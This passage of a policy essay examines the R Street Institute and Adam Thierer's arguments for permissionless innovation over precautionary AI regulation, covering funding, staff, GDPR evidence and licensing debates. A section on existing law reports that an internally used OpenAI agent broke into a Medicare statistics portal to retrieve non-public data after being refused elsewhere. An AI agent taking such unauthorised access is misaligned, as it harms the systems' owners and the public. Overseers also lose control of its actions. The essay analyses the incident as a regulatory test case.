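# The R Street Institute and Adam Thierer's case against precautionary AI regulation

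## The institute, its leaders and its technology staff

The R Street Institute is a centre-right think tank in Washington, D.C. that argues for free markets and "limited, effective government". It works on insurance, energy, criminal justice, elections and public health as well as technology. Adam Thierer, its best-known commentator on artificial intelligence, argues that developers should be free to build and release AI systems without asking the government first, and that the law should address harms when they appear. He has made this case for years in books, policy studies, testimony and letters to governors, usually to oppose a specific proposal for a licence, a mandatory audit or a new state AI statute.

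### Origins and size

R Street's founders came from the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that publicly disputes the scientific consensus on climate change. Eli Lehrer ran Heartland's Washington office and its insurance programme. On May 3, 2012, Heartland put up a digital billboard near Chicago showing Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs, over a caption in which he professed belief in global warming. Heartland took the billboard down within a day, but the insurance staff, who had learned of the campaign from an emailed press release, still decided to leave. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer* (2025) recounts that Lehrer took the entire unit with him and started R Street with five employees and $700,000 in annual revenue. R Street Institute's *About R Street* gives the founding date as June 1, 2012. The institute is named after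 a quiet residential street in Washington, and its offices are on K Street, the traditional address of the city's lobbyists.

By 2024 the institute's revenue had reached $15.1 million and its expenses were $14.5 million, according to ProPublica's *R Street Institute*, which draws on the tax returns that American nonprofits must file. The institute employed 90 people that year.

R Street supports some kinds of government action. It has supported a carbon tax, and it works regularly with environmental charities such as Friends of the Earth. It has also made one exception to its rule against taking government money. In 2020 it accepted a federally backed loan of between $1 million and $2 million under the pandemic scheme for small employers, which Lehrer defended as the sort of emergency in which R Street favours intervention. Thierer's position on AI therefore does not simply follow from the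 institute's general outlook and needs its own arguments.

### Who pays for the work

Roughly half of R Street's support comes from foundations and half from corporations, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The foundation half is fairly easy to trace because large foundations publish their grants. Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* records a March 2024 grant of $1.25 million over two years for general operations. Carnegie Corporation's *R Street Institute* records a June 2025 general support grant, described mostly in terms of elections. One grant bears directly on technology. The Knight Foundation gave $700,000 for research on how policy might improve the quality of online information, according to tax data collected by Cause IQ. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, which also draws on tax filings, puts foundation and other nonprofit grants at $28.3 million between 2018 and 2025.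 Hewlett was by far the largest of these funders, at about $7.1 million.

The corporate half of R Street's funding can't be traced in the same way. R Street posts its tax returns, but American charities of its type are allowed to omit donors' names from the public copy, and it doesn't post a donor list with them. If half of its roughly $15 million a year comes from companies, there is no public record of which companies gave about $7 million a year. LittleSis, a database maintained by volunteers, lists Google alongside several foundations on its R Street page, but it gives no amount or year, so this is only weak evidence that Google is a donor.

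Other Washington think tanks disclose more about their funders than R Street does. Brookings (2026) does not let corporate donors remain anonymous, and Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each appear in the $500,000 to $999,999 band of its list for the second half of 2025. The Niskanen Center (2026), which is closer to R Street in politics and size, publishes a monthly list of funders who gave $10,000 or more, though donors can opt out of being named (one entry is an anonymous $500,000).

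This evidence neither establishes nor rules out that technology companies pay for R Street's AI work. Thierer had published his general case in a book well before R Street hired him, which suggests that he did not adopt it to please R Street's donors. But he was then working at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University that may have had similar funding. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* includes Mercatus among 58 groups that had received money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon. In a dispute over energy policy, R Street said that the identity of its donors is not material to the substance of a policy debate, according to a statement quoted by InfluenceWatch. Donors' identity does not affect whether an argument is valid, but it may affect which arguments get staff and money.

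### Leaders and technology staff

Lehrer is still president. He oversees operations, makes major strategic decisions, deals with supporters and is ultimately responsible for everything the institute publishes, according to The Daily Economy's *Eli Lehrer*. He began as a reporter at The Washington Times and later wrote speeches for Bill Frist, then the Senate Republican leader, before going to Heartland. Erica Schoder, the executive director, is a co-founder and was R Street's first hire. She has managed its growth to more than 80 people and is now studying for a master's degree on big data, AI and the future of democratic governance, according to R Street Institute's profile *Erica Schoder*.

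Mark Dalton, the senior policy director for technology and innovation, leads the institute's work on technology and cybersecurity. He is a computer scientist who came from the US Navy's centre for undersea warfare, where he was chief engineer for cybersecurity. The R Street Institute's profile *Mark Dalton* also mentions research on autonomous systems that use reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and reward.

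Six fellows write on technology alongside Dalton. All seven signed the institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published on November 4, the day after elections that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Thierer, Wayne Brough and Spence Purnell are resident senior fellows. Josh Withrow, Nicholas Thielman and Ed Tarnowski are resident fellows. Thielman's post is the newest. He was still working in federal government affairs in July 2026, cultivating contacts in Congress and the executive branch. Before joining R Street, he researched monetary and financial policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

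Their subjects differ more than their conclusions do. In the November article, Thierer covers AI governance and the growth of state AI laws. Thielman covers AI and jobs, along with telecommunications equipment and radio spectrum. He maintains that there is no clear evidence yet that AI is affecting labour markets at all, and that Congress should press states to loosen occupational licensing before it pays for new retraining or benefit schemes. Purnell works on internet governance and online content. Tarnowski, who came from the school-choice group EdChoice, writes and produces multimedia on cybersecurity and AI, according to the R Street Institute's profile *Ed Tarnowski*. Brough is also credited on the joint article, and the wider programme he works in covers antitrust, telecommunications and intellectual property.

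Withrow focuses on antitrust and free speech. He joined in February 2022 from the National Taxpayers Union, according to a Politico Playbook item that R Street reposted, *Josh Withrow is joining the R Street Institute* (2022). His influence is visible in an article he and Thierer wrote in June 2026, when the press was reporting a possible bargain between the White House and the large technology firms. The firms would support a package of online safety bills in return for some federal preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state AI laws. Preemption is one of Thierer's main goals, but R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urges the companies to refuse the bargain because the two men consider the safety bills unconstitutional. The article is some evidence that the technology team does not just follow the industry's immediate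 interest, though both men share the industry's goal of preemption.

In November 2026 Jeremy Dalrymple, who works on governance and is not on the technology team, published R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026). It calls on the leaders of both parties to restart the Office of Technology Assessment, the in-house body that advised Congress on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Thierer mostly asks legislators to hold back, whereas the letter calls on them to become better judges of technology, which could lead them to regulate less or more.

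### Thierer's career

Thierer has written on technology policy since 1991 and has spent his working life in free-market organisations. He worked early on at the Adam Smith Institute in London, the Heritage Foundation, where he was a fellow in economic policy, and Cato, where he directed telecommunications studies. In 2005, according to Cato Unbound's *Adam Thierer*, he moved to the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank for the digital economy, and he later became its president. When it closed he went to Mercatus, where he worked from 2010 to 2022, according to Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer*. R Street Institute's profile *Adam Thierer* also lists twelve years at Mercatus before he joined R Street in 2022. He is also a visiting senior fellow at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group.

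He has published ten books, of which two matter most for AI. *Permissionless Innovation*, whose revised edition appeared in 2016, names the default he prefers and makes the general argument for it. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020) is about innovators who do not always conform to legal or social norms. Thierer argues that society should accept some of this behaviour, and often welcome it, because it drives growth and keeps governments answerable to the public. Neither book is chiefly about AI, and he formed his position before the current generation of AI models existed. This raises the question of whether a rule of thumb based on the internet, drones and ride-sharing also suits AI.

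Thierer also served on the AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The commission issued its report in March 2023. A year later, at a House hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", Thierer asked Congress for a national framework based on flexible standards that companies, officials and other interested parties would negotiate and keep revising. The framework would use existing agencies' powers in each sector instead of creating a new AI regulator, and it would preempt state and local laws that conflict with one another. He said the most important element was that government should not treat new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", and he accused President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI of doing so.

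### How the institute works

R Street does research, but much of its effort goes into particular bills and regulatory proceedings. A running list that Thierer kept until April 2025 illustrates this mix. Between March and June 2023 he published four numbered policy studies, on AI and jobs, what he calls innovation culture, flexible governance, and existential risk. In June 2023 he also filed comments with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, which was then asking how to hold AI developers accountable. Anyone may file such comments, and think tanks routinely do. In September 2026 Withrow filed comments with the Federal Trade Commission on prices that sellers tailor to individual customers, titled *R Street Comments on FTC's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*.

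The state work is closer to lobbying. In early 2025 Thierer testified against AI bills in Virginia, Nebraska and Connecticut within about a month. In Virginia, he opposed HB 2094, a bill on "high-risk" AI systems, on January 27. On February 20 he and Robert Melvin, who handles R Street's relations with state governments in the Northeast, wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin against the same bill. On March 25 he published an article naming Virginia and Texas as states that were steering away from European-style regulation. R Street has staff for state government relations in several regions and a separate team for Congress. It also signs joint letters with like-minded groups, including two in 2024 on SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models.

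In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and Thielman responded the following week with R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). The title reflects the paper's tone, which is much more heated than that of the policy studies. R Street counts about 600 media mentions and interviews a year, which shows that its work gets attention, but it is much harder to determine how many votes or vetoes the work has changed.

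### Rules before and after the fact

Most of Thierer's disputes are about when the law should apply. A before-the-fact (*ex ante*) rule requires a company to do something, such as complete an audit or impact assessment or obtain a licence, before or while it develops or releases a product. An after-the-fact (*ex post*) rule applies once someone has done harm or broken the law, as with liability for negligence or consumer fraud. For example, a before-the-fact rule might require a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to assess it for bias before the first sale. With an after-the-fact rule, the firm could sell the software at once, and a rejected applicant or a civil rights agency could take action if it discriminated.

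Thierer prefers after-the-fact rules. He often describes the choice as one between "outputs" and "inputs", and argues that lawmakers should focus on how an AI system performs, not on the processes that produced it. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. A law requiring developers to test a model's behaviour before release would concern outputs but would still be a before-the-fact rule.

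This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators often define them by inputs, such as the computing power or money used to train them, partly because those quantities are known before anyone has seen what the model can do.

Thierer's reliance on after-the-fact law is also in tension with his position on Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. In the principles he attached to his 2024 testimony, he wrote that the most important tools would probably be existing consumer protection and anti-fraud law and some agencies' power to recall products, and he was willing to give enforcers more resources. But he also wanted Congress, ideally, to extend Section 230 to AI systems. That would stop some injured people from suing, which is one of the main ways after-the-fact law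 works. He replies that a large number of lawsuits would also hold back innovation. He may be right, but the case for waiting until harm occurs is weaker if injured people then have fewer remedies.

States and Congress can write rules of either kind. States have broad authority over safety, consumer protection and business conduct within their borders, while Congress can regulate commerce that crosses state lines. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. After the 2026 midterms, Thierer predicted that the new Congress would not pass a comprehensive AI law and that the states would keep legislating. He expected state legislation to grow mainly in chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and then in robotics.

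## Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Thierer prefers after-the-fact rules because of a general theory of how governments should treat new technology, which he developed in books about the internet. Thierer (2023) applies the theory to AI in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, asking lawmakers to choose between two "policy defaults", or standards an innovator faces before releasing a product. Under the precautionary principle, the law holds back a new technology until its makers show that it is acceptably safe. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and release new technology without prior approval, and the law responds to harms that someone can show.

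Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle are both defaults, so they allow exceptions. The precautionary principle requires developers to show that a product is safe before release, while permissionless innovation leaves it to regulators or injured people to show harm afterwards. Thierer is objecting to that burden on developers when he says precaution treats inventions as "guilty until proven innocent". The comparison with a criminal trial is of limited help. Courts presume innocence because jailing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and it isn't obvious that keeping a safe product off the market for a year is the same kind of wrong. American law already makes drug companies and aircraft manufacturers prove safety first. Whether AI developers should have to do the same depends on how bad it is to block a safe product compared with releasing a dangerous one.

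Thierer thinks blocking safe products is by far the more common and damaging mistake. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicted that a win for the precautionary principle would bring fewer services, worse goods, higher prices, slower growth and a lower standard of living.

### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle has no single agreed wording. In its strong form, it forbids any activity that might endanger public health or safety unless the person proposing it proves that it is safe. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) call this the "hard" principle and reject it. They argue that every revolutionary technology carries some risk and that a ban can do more harm than what it bans.

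Weaker forms of the principle require much less. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows early action without requiring the innovator to prove anything. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, similarly define the principle as acting on possible future harms before there is full certainty. According to Winter and Bullock, the European Union's version involves weighing the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. Some scholars apply the principle only to catastrophes, arguing that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs a large chance of an ordinary benefit.

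Thierer's arguments mostly apply to the strong form, which some legal scholars do support. He quotes their proposal for "unlawfulness by default" for AI, which would require developers to show that a system is harmless before deploying it. But he also treats this as what precaution generally means. In a table contrasting the two approaches, he associates precaution with top-down planning, stability and fear of risk, and permissionless innovation with experimentation and resilience. Rosner and Bakir complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as hostility to technology itself, and Thierer presents it similarly in his table.

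The two-way choice also conflates how much care a developer should take before release with whether the law should require that care. Thierer separates these when he discusses the "AI Bill of Rights", a non-binding document that the Biden White House published in 2022. He finds many of its recommendations unobjectionable as voluntary practices, including that developers regularly check their algorithms for negative impacts, but he objects to making such practices mandatory. That leaves a middle ground of light but compulsory duties, such as reporting serious incidents to a government agency, and conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified trigger occurs.

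Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending freely on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. They support reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers and government testing of models. To show how light such duties can be, they cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

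Thierer distrusts light duties because he thinks they grow. His main example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental impact of their major projects. The assessments were once a few pages long but now average more than 600 pages, with appendices of over 1,000, and take four and a half years. This is good evidence against copying that model for AI, since an agency has to finish the assessment before it can go ahead with a project. It's weaker evidence against a duty to report, which doesn't require anyone to wait for an answer.

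### The four premises

Thierer does not set out his case as a formal argument, but it has roughly this structure:

1. People learn to make technology safe mainly by using it and correcting their errors.
2. Delay has victims too, namely the people whom the delayed technology would have helped.
3. Light rules in the 1990s made the United States the leader in internet technology, while caution held Europe back.
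4. Existing law, courts, product recalls, standards and other flexible tools can deal with real harms as they appear.

He concludes that free release should be the default for AI, with an exception for some very serious harms.

### Learning from error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning safety by trial and error. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* argued that taking risks makes life safer. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes his distinction between two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". Trial without error, which he also called anticipation, relies on a central authority to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Trial and error builds resilience, the ability to recover from mistakes and do better afterwards.

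Wildavsky doubted that any central authority could foresee most of the dangers of a new technology. If many people try things on a small scale, they discover dangers that nobody predicted, and each failure does relatively little harm. A rule that requires today's safest practice ends this search and prevents further improvement. It can also push people towards something worse. In his example, as summarised by Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with one they know much less about.

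On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Four days later, in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

The argument for learning by trial and error fits a lot of software well. If a chatbot gives bad recipes, users complain and the company fixes it. But people can learn from an error only if they survive it, notice it and can trace it to its cause. When hiring software discriminates, people may neither notice the error nor trace it, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern. The argument also gives no reason to oppose testing before release, since a developer who tries to make a model misbehave in a laboratory is learning by trial and error too, with fewer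 people at risk.

### The victims of delay

Thierer wants lawmakers to consider the people who lose out when regulators delay a useful product, as well as the victims when regulators approve a dangerous one. The victims of a dangerous product are easier to identify, because people rarely find out that they would have benefited from a delayed one. One of his examples is the radio spectrum. At a hearing in 1959, the Federal Communications Commission laughed at an economist who suggested that it auction the airwaves, and it didn't hold auctions until the 1990s. Thierer admits that nobody can know how much earlier nationwide wireless services would have arrived otherwise, but he thinks the loss was probably large.

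Nuclear power is a stronger example, and critics of Thierer accept it. Winter and Bullock write that regulation, by making nuclear energy so expensive, has probably caused hundreds of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution.

These cases show that caution can kill, but not how often it does. Estimates of what society loses by waiting for a technology that doesn't exist yet are as speculative as estimates of its dangers. Thierer criticises "regulation by hypothesis", but the cures and products he fears losing are also hypothetical. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* describes a fairer test, proposed by Wildavsky, under which a safety rule must save more people than it kills. The strong precautionary principle fails this test because it doesn't count the deaths that precaution causes. The cost-benefit version might well pass, depending on the rule.

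### The American internet and European caution

Thierer's historical evidence starts with American telephones and broadcasting. For most of the twentieth century, companies in these industries needed licences to operate, and regulators controlled prices and often kept out competitors. He contrasts them with computing, which was "born free" of any special regulator. He credits three decisions in the 1990s with extending that freedom to the internet. The Clinton administration opened the network to commerce. Congress passed a telecommunications law in 1996 that barely mentioned the internet, apart from the liability shield in Section 230. In July 1997 the White House said in a published framework that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid unnecessary rules. By 2021 the digital economy accounted for 10.3% of American output and 8 million jobs.

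Those figures show how large the sector became but not why. The 1990s are also an imperfect test of Thierer's wider theory. Section 230 weakened liability during the boom, when there were also few prior rules, so the boom can't show that courts are an adequate substitute for such rules.

His evidence on Europe is thinner. In the March 2023 study, Thierer writes that EU rules "decimated" the continent's information technology sector, but he supports such claims mostly with opinion articles, several by himself and his R Street colleagues. He also cites a European Commission estimate that one requirement of the EU's AI Act, a quality management system, would cost $193,000 to $330,000 at the start and $71,400 a year after that. This would be a negligible expense for a frontier developer but might matter to a small company.

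Some of the better evidence supports Thierer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, let economists measure the drawbacks of European rules. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run. This estimate excludes any gain in privacy. Because the study compares apps over time, it is also difficult to separate the law's effects from other changes in the store.

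*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The study covers only the first few months, when uncertainty about enforcement was probably greatest. If some investors moved their money from European to American companies, the method would also overstate the loss, because it would count the same money as both a European fall and an American rise.

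Both studies suggest that heavy compliance duties reduce entry and investment. Neither can explain why Europe fell behind, because Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before GDPR took effect in 2018. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers another explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that European start-ups face a market divided by differing national laws and languages, and that they have much less capital to draw on than American ones. Harsh bankruptcy laws also punish founders who fail, and Europe attracts fewer skilled immigrants. If she is right, an American law modelled on a European one would not leave America with a technology sector like Europe's, because American companies would keep their investors and their large home market. GDPR could still have done damage even if her account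 is true. The evidence supports Thierer's narrower claim that such rules are expensive, but his claim that regulation was the main cause of Europe's lag goes well beyond it.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Trial and error is a poor method if people can't recover from the first serious error. Wildavsky acknowledged this in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where he and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

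Thierer makes a similar exception in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), where he says precautionary limits are most justifiable when a harm is very likely, concrete, imminent, permanent, catastrophic, "or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks lethal autonomous weapons and pervasive automated policing with facial recognition may qualify for some precaution.

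The scope of the exception depends on how the word "or" is read. If any one of these features is enough, the exception covers medical software, self-driving cars and much else that can injure people, and the default applies to very few high-stakes uses. If a harm must have most of them, including high probability, the exception leaves out the case that worries people about advanced AI, an irreversible disaster of uncertain probability. Thierer's treatment of advanced AI suggests he intends the narrower reading.

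Winter and Bullock criticise Thierer by name on this point. They argue that the case for leaving AI to the market usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubt that AI will become extremely powerful. Few people would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, however much they dislike the regulation of nuclear power plants. If AI acquires comparable military uses, they write, some government oversight will be unavoidable. Governments can't wait until then to prepare, because recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and writing workable powers takes years. An unprepared government would probably regulate late and badly, which would hurt both the industry and the public.

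Thierer had already answered a related objection in the June 2023 study. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that humanity's approach to existential risks, which threaten its survival, "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer replies that this doesn't justify making precaution the default, and he spends most of the study on the difficulty of enforcing it. He argues that governments won't agree to stop while their rivals continue. In March 2023, around the time an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the British government was promoting a £900 million plan for AI research computing. Countries can also break treaties they have signed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge bioweapons programme. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible safeguard, but Thierer thinks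 it could produce a global tyranny, which would itself be a catastrophe. He also argues that blocking AI would deprive the world of tools for reducing other dangers.

Instead of a global regulator, Thierer recommends professional codes, voluntary standards, cooperation within small groups of countries, and constant communication between governments and developers. He accepts that one or two governments may have to act alone against a clear and immediate threat to national security.

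These are strong arguments against a worldwide ban. Winter and Bullock share some of them, including the worry that AI research would continue in authoritarian states. But the arguments have little bearing on a domestic duty for a handful of American companies to test their models or report what they find, which requires neither a treaty nor surveillance of every laboratory. Thierer's point that people can do AI research on ordinary consumer hardware is also less relevant to frontier models, since training one takes data centres full of specialised chips, which a government can locate.

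Thierer's historical analogy is weaker still. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life might end before the end of the century unless a single world government took control of the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. But surviving once is little evidence that the danger was small, and states did restrict nuclear materials during those decades. Thierer concedes that nobody can tell how much those restrictions contributed to humanity's survival.

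### Existing law and the Medicare breach

Thierer proposes governing AI flexibly, beginning with "soft law", meaning informal norms such as industry codes, technical standards and private certification. One example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide that helps developers identify risks. Consumer protection laws and recall powers, which he also stressed in his 2024 testimony, back up these norms, along with lawsuits by injured people. Companies also want to protect their reputations.

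Thierer acknowledges that soft law is harder to enforce than ordinary law, so his approach depends heavily on agencies and courts. To support his reliance on courts, he cites an essay about driverless cars, whose author concluded that American judges had generally handled new products well. Wildavsky was less confident in the courts. A 1988 Cato Institute review of his book noted with surprise that he was highly critical of the tort system, which lets injured people claim damages. The reviewer disagreed with him, arguing that compensating the victims of a new technology makes its risks easier to accept.

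An incident in Australia tests these tools. Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. OpenAI was using it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

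| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
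| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |

The damage appears to have been small. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised. A defender of Thierer could say that trial and error worked, since the agent exposed a weakness and the agency set about repairing it. But for 83 days, only OpenAI, which had caused the breach, was in a position to tell the agency about it.

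Australia had been following something close to Thierer's advice. It dropped plans for ten mandatory AI "guardrails" in 2025, the news site Region (2026) reported, and the government described its approach to AI as building on existing law. Most of the tools on Thierer's list were hard to apply to this incident. OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone, so there was no product to recall. Customers can't punish a company for an incident they haven't heard of, and a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to keep quiet. If no patient lost anything, it's hard to see who could sue. Computer crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are difficult to apply to a company whose software broke in while doing a research task. Requiring prior approval only for public releases would not have covered the agent either.

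After-the-fact law is therefore not enough on its own when harm is hidden at first. Someone has to look for incidents, and here only OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done. The company then needs a reporting deadline, which would have mattered most in the four weeks between August 12 and September 10. The report also has to reach an official whose job is to act on it, since the Australian agency took five days after the email to confirm the problem, and national officials waited another four. The law also has to include a penalty that doesn't depend on an injured person coming forward.

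Ordinary data breach rules may not provide this. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a possible power to make outside organisations quickly report breaches involving government identifiers such as Medicare numbers. OpenAI says the agent took no personal information, so that power would probably not have applied. The Australian government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

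Thierer could accept most of these additions. In the June 2023 study, he lists whistleblower processes among existing tools that can help with AI risks. A duty to report incidents would not have stopped OpenAI from building or running the agent. It would still require one rule that applies before any incident, which is that companies keep records, because they need those records to search for a breach.

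## Licensing, SB 1047 and government approval of AI models

A licensing law goes further than a duty to keep records or report incidents because the developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. An audit law requires an outsider to check the developer's work, a disclosure law requires the developer to publish or report information, and liability makes it pay for harm afterwards. None of these lets an official refuse a release, although an audit comes close to a licence if the developer can't release anything without the auditor's certificate. Thierer tends to blur the difference by calling many before-the-fact rules "permission slips".

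### The case against an "FDA for algorithms"

On May 16, 2023, senators questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other witnesses about licensing powerful AI through a new federal agency. The witnesses were at least partly in favour. Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replied the next month in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States.

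Thierer and Chilson doubt that anyone could give an AI agency a sensible remit. AI has uses in every industry, and the risks of police software have little in common with those of music software. Existing agencies already understand fields such as transport and medicine, so an agency with power over all AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. This is a convincing objection to a single regulator for all AI, but it has less force against one that deals only with frontier models. The essay's test for a new agency is an unmet need for special expertise, and the transport and consumer safety agencies don't already assess whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon.

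They also expect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large developers that help write the rules can raise their smaller rivals' costs. The evidence is mixed. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's own bill in 2024, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Most of the big companies evidently didn't see that bill as protection from competitors. But the bill did not create a licence, and a company might well welcome a federal agency it could influence while resisting lawsuits from a state.

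Like Thierer's wider theory, the 2023 essay objects to the delay that approval would cause. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal assessments would be out of date before anyone finished them, and each required signature would give opponents of AI a chance to block it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), whose writers refer to the 2023 essay as their own, uses beta blockers to illustrate the harm delay can do. The FDA approved the first of these heart drugs, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The 2026 essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives a year. It blames the incentives of officials, who are criticised when an approved drug does harm but not when people die waiting for a good one.

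That argument seems right about the incentives, but the essay's comparison of timescales is less fair. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model is often current. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and clinical trials that would be necessary even if the FDA made its decision immediately.

The 2023 essay also warned briefly that compulsory audits could let politicians meddle with speech on algorithmic platforms. Three years later, political control became the most topical of the objections.

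### The case for approval rules

There are good reasons for someone other than the developer to decide in advance whether a model can be released, at least for the most dangerous models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model, nobody can recall the copies. The threat of paying damages deters a company less if the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. And a developer that profits from a release is badly placed to judge whether it is safe enough.

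Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, add that American governments usually act after a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, was created after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think waiting for a disaster may be fatal with a system more intelligent than people. Under the approval rules they examine, a company would need permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it online, and would have to show safety through extensive testing and threat analysis.

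Mark and Scher acknowledge that Congress would have to pass a new law and that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. On free speech, they disagree with the 2026 essay, which suggests that drug-style approval of tools that generate speech would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government block on speech before it occurs. They expect courts to allow an approval scheme with proper procedural safeguards, and they think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The law on these questions is unsettled.

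How well would the FDA's method transfer? Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. In principle a regulator could apply that to frontier models, which developers already test. But they find four places where the fit is weak:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance, whereas a model's abilities change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools.
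- There is deep uncertainty about the harms. A clinical trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs, but nobody can put a reliable probability on many of the possible harms of AI.
- The risks may spread from one person or system to others, while most drugs mainly endanger the patient who takes them.
- Many different companies and people take part in building, adapting and using an AI system, so it is unclear which of them should apply for the licence.

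Carpenter and Ezell reject the FDA model only if a government applies it "simplistically". They think better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the problems. Their study supports Thierer and Chilson's case against copying the FDA now, but not ruling out government approval permanently.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained that most state AI bills dealt with harmful outputs such as misinformation or discrimination, but SB 1047 focused on how developers build models. Thierer prefers to regulate outputs, which rules out laws of this kind.

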